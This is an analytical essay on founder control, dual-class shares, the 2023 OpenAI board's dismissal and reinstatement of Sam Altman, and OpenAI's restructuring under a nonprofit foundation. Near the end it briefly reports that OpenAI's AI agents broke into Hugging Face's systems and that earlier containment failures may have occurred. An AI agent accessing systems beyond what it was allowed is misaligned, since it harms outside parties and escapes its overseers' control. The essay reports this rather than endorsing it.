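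There is good evidence that founders bargain in this way. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Aggarwal and colleagues of nearly 6,000 listings, in which founder-controlled dual-class companies rose from 3% of the total in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019. Founders were more likely to have control when private investors had more money to spend. Anthropic, which seems to have plenty of willing investors, plans to list with a single founders' share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

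Matching companies on size, industry and profit helps, but it does not control for investors' enthusiasm, which does not appear in the accounts. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that companies in high demand may get both high valuations and dual-class terms. Enthusiasm also tends to wear off, which could explain why the premium fades. It does not as easily explain why older dual-class companies are worth less than the companies they were matched with.

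Liang, Park and Zhang (2022) try to isolate the effect of dual-class shares by using founders' cultural traits and the involvement of Silicon Valley law firms to predict which companies adopt them. They find that companies with dual-class shares outperform after listing. But those law firms may also attract better startups, in which case the estimated effect of the share structure would include the effect of startup quality.

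A change of law is a cleaner test because it applies to popular and unpopular companies alike. Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, when they were very common there. In a 2025 study that Adams and Ferreira summarise, Moortgat and colleagues found that investors welcomed the ban at companies that had adopted the structure after they were founded, but reacted slightly negatively at companies that had used it from the start. Adams and Ferreira warn that the law affected every company at once, so the results are less certain than the number of companies suggests. Still, this very different market shows much the same pattern by age.

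### Fraud, investigations and lawsuits

Few studies directly test whether founder control leads to misconduct, and their results conflict. *Patrolling the Securities Laws* (Bai, Khurana and Wang, 2023) reports that companies with a founder as chief executive are less likely to face shareholder lawsuits, but 18% more likely than an average company to be under secret investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The 18% is relative, so if the SEC were investigating 10% of all companies, it would be investigating 11.8% of those with founder-CEOs.

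One explanation is that founders do more that deserves investigation and shareholders fail to notice. Another is that the SEC is quicker to suspect famous founders, whether or not they have done anything wrong. The lower number of lawsuits is also ambiguous, because Bai and colleagues note that founder-led companies have less volatile share prices, and investors usually sue after a sharp fall. By the same logic, the large multi-class companies in MSCI's sample may attract more suits than their single-class peers, regardless of how honest their managers are.

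The study also tests founder leadership rather than founder control. In Adams and Ferreira's data, a founder was chief executive at 47% of dual-class companies and 38% of single-class companies when the company went public. Single-class companies are far more numerous, so most founder-CEOs ran companies that had no class of shares with extra votes.

Accounting studies offer a little support for controlled companies. Palas and Solomon, in *The Quality of Earnings Information in Dual-Class Firms*, compared financial reports from 2012 to 2017, using corrections to past accounts as an outside check. Adams and Ferreira read the results as a sign that dual-class companies report more reliably. Managers whom shareholders cannot easily remove may have less reason to inflate each quarter's earnings. But reliable accounts do not rule out other abuses, since a founder can overpay for a relative's business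 and still record the price accurately.

Researchers disagree about whether controlled companies have less independent boards. Baran and Forst studied 189 dual-class companies from 2000 to 2012 and found that boards were less independent where the gap between insiders' voting power and their ownership stake was larger. Adams and Ferreira, with a larger and more recent sample, found no meaningful difference between dual-class and single-class boards. But they lacked data on true independence, so they counted directors who were not executives, which cannot show whether a director would vote against the founder who chose them.

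Lawsuits are also rare, which makes differences in lawsuit rates hard to detect. According to *Getting Back to the Source*, about 2% of companies face a lawsuit in a given year, and many more run a substantial risk without being sued. With 500 companies in each group, a lawsuit rate 18% above normal would mean about 12 suits a year instead of 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. There are far too few frontier AI companies to compare their lawsuit rates this way.

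### The argument over sunset clauses

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue for sunset clauses partly because a founder's advantage fades over time, and partly because of the founder's incentives. They argue that founders will keep control even after it becomes harmful, because a founder who gives it up loses all of its private benefits and receives only a fraction of the resulting gain.

The fading premium supports their view of the founder's advantage. Voluntary change is also rare, which supports their view of incentives. Only about 18% of the dual-class companies that Cremers and colleagues studied moved to a single class within nine years. The study's findings favour a time limit of at least seven years. According to *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2026), the annual number of shareholder proposals about dual-class structures in 2021–2023 was nearly three times the average of the previous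 decade.

One reply is that investors choose whether to buy. If they valued a sunset clause, they would pay more for shares that came with one, and founders would offer it. Gompers and colleagues found no reliable abnormal returns on dual-class shares, which suggests that buyers had already allowed for the risk. Tallarita (2024) doubts that the terms are bargained over so carefully, and conjectures that they spread largely through market norms that lawyers pass on. If so, the lack of a sunset clause may reflect what a law firm's previous clients did. This weakens the claim that existing terms are the best available, although it doesn't show that regulators would choose better ones.

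Adams and Ferreira point out that founders might also respond to a mandatory sunset by selling less stock to the public or staying private. This objection is serious for AI companies because the leading ones have raised tens of billions of dollars without listing. A rule that kept them private would leave them with fewer disclosure duties and would have no public shareholders to protect.

Another reply is that dual-class shares do not keep chief executives in their jobs. Adams and Ferreira estimate that, over the ten years after listing, chief executives spend 6.24 years in the job at dual-class companies and 6.53 years at single-class ones. In a 2025 study of 79 dual-class companies, Aran, Broughman and Pollman found that chief executives resigned or lost their jobs about as often as at single-class companies. However, 32% of the single-class companies were acquired, compared with 16% of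 the dual-class ones, and a takeover can also remove a bad manager.

These figures are reassuring about the average company, though a founder can still do a lot of damage in six years. The figures are weaker evidence about founders with overwhelming control. In Field and Lowry's sample, the chief executive held less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60% of dual-class companies. Aran and colleagues found no link between a chief executive's voting power and turnover, but they studied so few companies that they could easily have missed one.

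Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner argue that separating votes from ownership can make a founder easier to replace. In their model, the person in charge knows more than a bidder about what the company is worth. If control comes with a large block of equity, that person can use this knowledge to hold out for a high price, and a worthwhile change of leader may fall through. A bidder who needs to buy only the votes has less to negotiate. But this works only if the bidder can buy the votes. At SpaceX and many other companies, high-vote shares become ordinary ones when an outsider buys them, so a bidder cannot buy the founder's control this way.

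That kind of conversion is itself a sunset clause. Marc Moore argued for a transfer-based approach on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2019. It avoids setting an arbitrary date, but it never takes effect if the founder doesn't sell. Kim and Michaely found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had some kind of sunset clause, but that most depended on transfers or ownership levels, which the controller decides. They suggest a limit based on the company's age or a periodic vote by the holders of ordinary shares. The vote looks better, because companies age at different speeds and shareholders could renew a founder's control for as long as they thought it was working.

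## When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

Most studies of founder control count votes and board seats, which measure legal power, the right to make a decision. Practical power is the ability to make the decision last, and it depends on whether employees, investors and business partners accept it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who had no special voting rights. Within five days it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

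### How four directors became a majority

The board governed the charity that controlled OpenAI's for-profit business. It had nine members at the start of 2023, but three resigned during the year. That left Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist), and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. According to OpenAI (2023), the independent directors held no equity in the company.

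Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony from October 2025, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The three resignations gave him an opportunity, because four votes would have failed on a board of nine but were a bare majority of six. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the directors could have dismissed Altman as chief executive but not removed him from the board. But OpenAI's charity had no shareholders, and its bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director in writing, without notice or a meeting.

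The seats stayed empty partly because the directors could not agree on whom to appoint. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that the board had considered several AI safety researchers, while Altman generally proposed people from commercial startups. Toner agreed that he was stalling and had contributed to the deadlock. The delay may have led to his dismissal, because three new directors on his side would have left his opponents without a majority.

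### Five days in November

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on Thursday 16 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman signed a document dismissing Altman. They announced the dismissal the next day, writing that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board and expected him to stay on as an executive, but he quit within hours.

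Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's return while looking for alternatives. Toner told her colleagues about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about this and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks soon ended because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. According to Lopatto (2026), the board also discussed making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI.

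On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft, which had pledged $13 billion to OpenAI, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft was also willing to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff.

By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, one of the four remaining directors, also signed. The other three, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, still had a legal majority, and no shareholders could vote them out. Yet late on Tuesday they agreed to bring Altman back.

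D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat. Two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. Altman returned to the board in March 2024, when three more directors joined. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried about the replacements' lack of safety experience, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

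### Why the decision did not hold

The dismissal put a sale of employees' shares at risk. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. In a text message that weekend, quoted by Heath, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying staff for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. The lower figure is an average of more than $32 million for each of 770 employees, though the real division was surely very uneven. The share sale went ahead after Altman returned.

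Not everyone who changed sides did so for money. Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), but he testified that he had not worried about losing his equity and had backed down because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. He had an interest in saying this, but someone mainly concerned about his shares would probably not have voted for the dismissal.

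Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable because they could move there together. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, as Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files* notes, but it had leverage without one. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, Microsoft had rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property except artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If it had hired the staff too, it could have continued much of OpenAI's work without OpenAI.

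Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement and said he had been trying to stabilise OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. His role seems to have been larger than that. In texts to Murati, Altman wrote that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that an arrangement he was trying to get the board to accept "doesn't work". If Altman's account is accurate, the head of a company with no vote on OpenAI's board was helping to decide which terms were acceptable.

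OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. She had a point legally, because a charity's directors serve its purpose and have no duty to keep a business alive for its own sake. But it was a weak bargaining position, because most of the employees would have gone on building the same technology at Microsoft, where no charity could overrule them.

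The directors also made mistakes. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in his 52-page memo to the independent directors, but the directors had not made sure that she would defend the decision. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said that she had criticised Altman's management but wanted him to remain chief executive, and that she pressed the board for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that even Shear, whom the directors had just hired, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing.

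The directors had a reason to keep their plans secret before the dismissal. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he believed that if Altman knew about the board's discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". If the directors had consulted Microsoft and senior staff first, Altman would almost certainly have found out, and one lost vote would have ended the attempt. But this does not explain why they gave so few reasons after dismissing him.

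### The reasons they gave under oath

The directors' reasons became public in detail mainly because Musk sued OpenAI. The case had produced thousands of pages of evidence by May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

Toner testified that the board acted on "a pattern of behavior" and not a single event, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report. In her deposition McCauley confirmed six incidents that had contributed to the decision:

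- Altman delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told directors that a safety board had approved three additions to the GPT-4 model, when it had not approved all of them.
- He did not disclose that a test version of GPT-4 had gone out in India without a safety review.
- He did not tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He falsely claimed that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board.
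- He falsely claimed that OpenAI's legal department had said the GPT-4 Turbo model did not need a safety review.

Toner added that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, even though he sat on the board as someone with no financial interest in the company. She also said Altman and Brockman tried to remove D'Angelo in April 2023. Altman cited a conflict of interest, but Toner said D'Angelo's business was clearly allowed under the rules the board had agreed on. She thought they wanted an excuse to remove him because he had begun to supervise the company more actively.

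Altman disputes this account. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". Some of the evidence was thin. Sutskever had relied on Murati for the claim about GPT-4 Turbo and never spoke to the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. By 2025 Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review. He had not spoken to several other people named in his memo either, because "it didn't occur to me".

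Even without Murati's screenshots, however, the directors knew whether anyone had told them about ChatGPT. Toner learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Zilis, who had left the board before the dismissal, also remembered its "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, though she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. McCauley likewise knew what she had and had not said about Toner. These incidents are the strongest part of the case against Altman because they support the board's stated reason even if every second-hand claim in the memo is wrong.

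Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a different explanation. In an email to colleagues that weekend, published by Internal Tech Emails (2026), he wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". That may explain why Sutskever acted, but not why three directors who did not work for Altman voted with him.

### Was the board wrong, or right but powerless?

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports that the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the speed of OpenAI's work or its finances. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith. But it had not foreseen how much the dismissal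 would destabilise the company and had not given Altman a chance to respond, according to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024).

OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached them. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, oversaw the work. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, partly because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. Sutskever said he had no reason to question either man's independence.

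The finding about product safety seems to conflict with McCauley's list, since four of her six incidents involve safety reviews or safety expertise. Both accounts could be accurate if the directors had no particular fear about GPT-4 Turbo but could no longer believe what Altman told them about safety checks. That distrust would itself be a serious problem for a board whose job was to keep AI development safe.

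Best of AI's *Review completed & Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI* summarises WilmerHale's overall view that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a weak defence of Altman, because boards are rarely required to dismiss a chief executive and may do so simply because they have lost confidence in one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, went further at the trial, testifying that a nonprofit board should not tolerate a chief executive who gives it unreliable information. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed their version of events was true. Still, it is hard to see how directors could supervise a company without reliable information from the person running it.

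The board probably had good enough grounds to dismiss Altman, but it handled the dismissal badly. It is less clear whether a better-prepared board would have won. Some employees might have hesitated if Murati had publicly confirmed her part in the dismissal and the directors had described the ChatGPT and startup fund incidents on the first day. But the employees' shares would still have been at risk, and Microsoft would still have had jobs for them.

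### Founders who lost despite their votes

Travis Kalanick at the ride-hailing company Uber and Adam Neumann at the office-rental company WeWork had strong legal rights but could not use them, which was the opposite of the problem OpenAI's directors had.

Kalanick's shares carried ten votes each. Benchmark, one of Uber's largest investors, calculated that he personally had about 16% of the votes, and he could also fill three of the eleven board seats. In June 2017, after months of scandals that included complaints of sexual harassment at the company, Benchmark and four other investors demanded his resignation in a letter. They had no simple way to force him out, but Uber was losing billions of dollars a year, and raising more money would have been difficult during a public fight with its main investors. Kalanick resigned as chief executive within a day and stayed on the board.

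Neumann's formal position was stronger, since he had a majority of WeWork's votes and could have replaced the directors. When WeWork published its prospectus in August 2019, his shares carried twenty votes each. The company's losses and Neumann's personal dealings with it alarmed investors, and its expected valuation fell from $47 billion to less than a third of that. WeWork badly needed the listing because banks had promised it a $6 billion loan only if it raised at least $3 billion from selling shares, and Neumann's voting control couldn't make investors buy them. Under pressure from directors and from SoftBank, the largest outside investor, he resigned as chief executive in September and cut his votes to three per share. SoftBank took control with a rescue package the following month.

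In each case, the winning side could withhold something the company needed within days or months. At OpenAI it was labour, and both the staff and Microsoft supported the chief executive. At Uber and WeWork it was money, and the investors wanted the founder gone. A founder's votes therefore offer less protection when the company is short of cash. Such pressure would work less well against Musk, at least until SpaceX has spent the money from its listing.

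Neither Altman nor the directors who dismissed him went to court over the dismissal. Musk's first lawsuit, filed three months later in February 2024, was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, though his lawyers used the episode as evidence. At Uber, by contrast, Benchmark sued Kalanick in August 2017, alleging that he had gained the power to fill three board seats by hiding misconduct from investors. A Delaware judge sent the dispute to arbitration, and Benchmark dropped it in January 2018, when SoftBank completed a large investment in Uber. The company gave up its high-vote shares as part of the settlement among its owners.

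WeWork's lawsuits were over a stock purchase tied to Neumann's departure. SoftBank had agreed to buy up to $3 billion of stock from existing shareholders, including as much as $970 million from Neumann, but withdrew in April 2020. Neumann and a committee of WeWork's directors sued SoftBank separately, and the parties settled in February 2021.

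## How OpenAI moved from nonprofit to for-profit

Just over a year after Altman's return, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the charity's control of the company. It dropped the plan about four months later, under pressure from two state attorneys general. Since October 2025 the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC), in which it initially owned about a quarter of the shares. The charity has remained a nonprofit throughout, but each restructuring changed how much of the business it controlled and how much of the profit it could expect.

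| Stage | Who controls the business | Who gets the profits |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 nonprofit | The charity's board | No private owner |
| 2019 capped-profit company | The charity's board | Investors and staff up to a cap, then the charity |
| December 2024 plan | A board the charity does not choose | All shareholders, without a cap |
| May 2025 plan | A board the charity chooses | All shareholders, without a cap |
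| October 2025 PBC | A board the charity chooses, with a veto for the charity's safety committee | All shareholders, without a cap; the charity starts with 26% and a warrant |

### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its founding documents, attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's registry of charities, irrevocably dedicate its property to its charitable purposes and bar any private person from benefiting from its income or assets. If OpenAI closes, any remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government. Only the directors could elect new directors, and in August 2017 the directors were Altman, Musk and Christopher Clark.

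A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so OpenAI depended mostly on gifts. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for research and computing. Investors in the subsidiary bought a claim on its future profits, but the nonprofit's board still managed the business. OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times the amount they invested, and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

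An investor who put in $10 million under the 100-times cap could receive at most $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $600 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it came to $1.5 billion, the charity would get the $500 million above the cap. The charity would therefore receive little unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which its founders thought possible if it built AGI.

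The charity also kept the right to decide what happened to AGI. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the charity could even have kept AGI off the market, since Microsoft had no rights to it. The statement comes from Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by a former OpenAI employee and two advocacy groups.

### The plan to give up control

By late 2024 much of OpenAI's funding depended on replacing this structure with ordinary shares. Investors who put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. The following spring SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

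OpenAI published its plan on 27 December 2024. The for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The charity would own a minority of the shares and pay for work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the charity's stake would be worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that this was 19% of OpenAI's most recent valuation, $157 billion, and 9% of the $340 billion valuation at which it was reportedly raising more money. In February a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, and the board rejected the offer. Musk owned a competitor and was suing OpenAI, so he may have wanted to obstruct the restructuring as much as to buy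 the assets. A charity's directors can also refuse a high bid if they think the buyer would serve its purpose badly. Even so, the board would have struggled to explain accepting $30 billion from insiders for roughly the same assets.

That month the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI was considering giving the charity special voting rights to defend against a hostile takeover by Musk. The charity's control was therefore useful to OpenAI's management for a reason unrelated to its mission, since it could help block a takeover, which is also why founders want high-vote shares.

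### What the law required

A charity may sell or reorganise its business, but its assets must keep serving its purpose, and it must receive fair value for whatever it gives up. If it sells something worth $100 billion for $30 billion, it has in effect given $70 billion to private owners.

State attorneys general enforce both rules, and OpenAI had to satisfy those of Delaware and California. OpenAI incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, after news of the plan broke but before OpenAI published it, and hired the investment bank Moelis as a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob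 Bonta, supervises any charity that does business or holds assets in the state, wherever it incorporated. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites this power as the basis for his review.

The two legal requirements led to different campaigns against the plan. On 9 April 2025 a group of California nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders asked Bonta to step in. According to Fortune, the group focused on whether the charity would receive fair market value. About two weeks later former OpenAI employees and others published Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, in which they argued that the charity should not give up control at all. They wrote that OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which is different from building it, and that giving up control would threaten that purpose.

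The argument about purpose seems stronger than the argument about price. A charity that runs a hospital could sell it and still provide health care by spending the money on clinics. It is much less clear what OpenAI's charity could buy that would give it as much influence over AGI as controlling a leading developer. If nothing would, a fair price would be necessary but not enough to justify giving up control.

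OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta dated 15 May, accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then, OpenAI had already conceded that the nonprofit would keep control.

### The reversal

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all, but that the for-profit business would still become a PBC and remove its profit caps. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. They had leverage because a lawsuit from either could have delayed the restructuring past the deadlines in OpenAI's funding deals.

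Not For Private Gain replied a week later that "control" now meant something weaker. Under the 2019 structure, the charity's board managed the business and had a legal duty to put the mission first in every decision. Under the new plan, the board would choose the directors of a public benefit corporation, who would have to balance the mission against investors' returns. A charity that appoints all of a company's directors may still have no say in their decisions.

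The remaining argument was mostly about money. In September 2025, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the charity's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen asked the two attorneys general to reject this arrangement. The consumer group argued that OpenAI had plainly been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, regardless of the charity's formal powers.

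OpenAI also needed a new agreement with Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the arrival of AGI is verified, whichever comes first. According to Not For Private Gain, Microsoft's wider rights to OpenAI's technology now include AGI.

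### What OpenAI promised the two states

OpenAI signed its agreement with California on 27 October 2025 and completed the restructuring the next day. California and Delaware each agreed not to object, on nearly identical conditions, but neither formally approved the restructuring. The agreement with California also settled an investigation by the state's attorney general, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

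The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but under the company's charter, so can a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote, dismissing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 90% of everyone else's shares, and would be impossible without Microsoft's. It will become easier if new share sales reduce the Foundation's percentage, though the Foundation could still choose the replacement.

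The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets, or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, create new shares with voting rights over directors. But the Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares.

The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. This duty is much stricter than that of an ordinary PBC's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has what California's agreement calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can stop the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

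The scope of the duty depends on which decisions count as safety and security. The agreement refers to the committee's existing practice and to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. A decision to withhold a model that could help hackers is clearly covered. Not For Private Gain expresses regret that the duty does not clearly extend to other conflicts between mission and profit, such as lobbying, where directors can again balance the two.

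The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a loss of its right to appoint directors, or any other material cut to its Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a proposal at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI must also tell him before any material change to the safety committee's authority, and must give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes. Senior people from the company must be available to meet California officials every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of public benefit corporations.

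### Whether the charity received enough

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, based on a $500 billion valuation of the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* adds that the Foundation holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. The Foundation gets these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year. It gets more shares the further the price is above that level, but OpenAI has not said how many.

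Outsiders cannot fully compare this with what the charity gave up, because OpenAI has not published the profit caps that applied by 2025 either. The charity's ordinary stake in the old company was reportedly about 2%, but it was also entitled to all profits above the caps. The table shows what the Foundation would receive, excluding the warrant, if the caps totaled $1 trillion and its 26% stake never shrank.

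| Total paid to all owners | Charity's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |

The new terms are far better for the charity if OpenAI becomes an ordinary giant company, but far worse if it becomes much more valuable than any company has ever been. OpenAI had defended the caps because AGI might make it that valuable. The warrant would make up some of the difference, but there is no way to tell how much without knowing its terms.

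The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the charity with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, argued in interviews about the earlier plan that control of such a company is itself valuable, so a charity that gives it up should receive more than the value of its share of the profits.

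This matters less after the May reversal because the Foundation kept part of its control. But the Foundation lost day-to-day authority over the business and its right to govern AGI. California's agreement depends on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity, but it includes no value for the lost powers.

OpenAI replies that independent financial advisers helped the charity's board, which approved the terms unanimously, and that the stake and warrant position the Foundation to gain more than any other owner in the long run. OpenAI executives Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam also stressed that the Foundation could start using its resources immediately (OpenAI). This is an advantage over the old structure, under which the large sums might never have arrived. But the Foundation has been slow to spend its resources. In March 2026, it planned to spend at least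 $1 billion over the next year, less than 1% of its wealth.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. This is only partly convincing, because according to OpenAI the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years. Releasing a dangerous model early would not help unless the company were still worth more in 2040. The Foundation's ordinary 26% stake also creates a similar incentive, since any delay that costs the company money costs the Foundation too.

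### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, were also directors of the company; the exception was Kolter. The Foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, but almost all the people who could use that power would be voting on themselves and their colleagues.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen went too far when he called the charity's control "illusory" on the grounds that it had never imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). The charity's board dismissed Altman in 2023, though it could not make the decision last. Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had formally asked for model delays twice, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance.

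OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, since directors who sit on the company's board should know more about the business than the directors who dismissed Altman did. But a director can learn all of this by attending board meetings as an observer, as Kolter does, without taking on a duty to shareholders. The agreement with California instead requires directors on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, which seems a weak remedy for a conflict of interest.

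If the Foundation's directors cared mainly about the company, the Class N shares would mostly protect them from its investors. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation's share of the votes to appoint OpenAI's directors exceeded its share of the equity by 74 percentage points, about twice Musk's gap at SpaceX. The important difference is that nobody at the Foundation owns its shares or can pass them on to heirs, although its directors still choose their own successors, as they did in 2015.

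### Who can enforce the promises

The Foundation owns enough shares to sue over how the company's directors balance their duties, but its directors would have to authorise a suit against a board made up largely of themselves. The two attorneys general are therefore the most likely to act. They can sue if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission. Disputes over California's agreement go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent.

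The notice requirement gives California three weeks to examine a proposal but no veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade a court. Bonta also relied "expressly and solely" on information from OpenAI, which makes problems harder to discover, although the agreement would be in doubt if that information was incomplete.

Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's compliance in early September 2026 using public evidence. It found no outright breach, but for many of the terms it could only presume that OpenAI was complying. The safety committee consisted of part-time directors, with no sign of dedicated staff, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It was not public whether the committee had known about earlier failures to contain the agents.

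Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the charity is a "grantmaking organization". That is a strange description of the charity, because it can stop the release of any OpenAI model. But Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the charity's legal powers.

### New directors and the plan to list

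Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Both banks are OpenAI customers. The appointments increased the overlap between the boards when OpenAI had until late October to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board.

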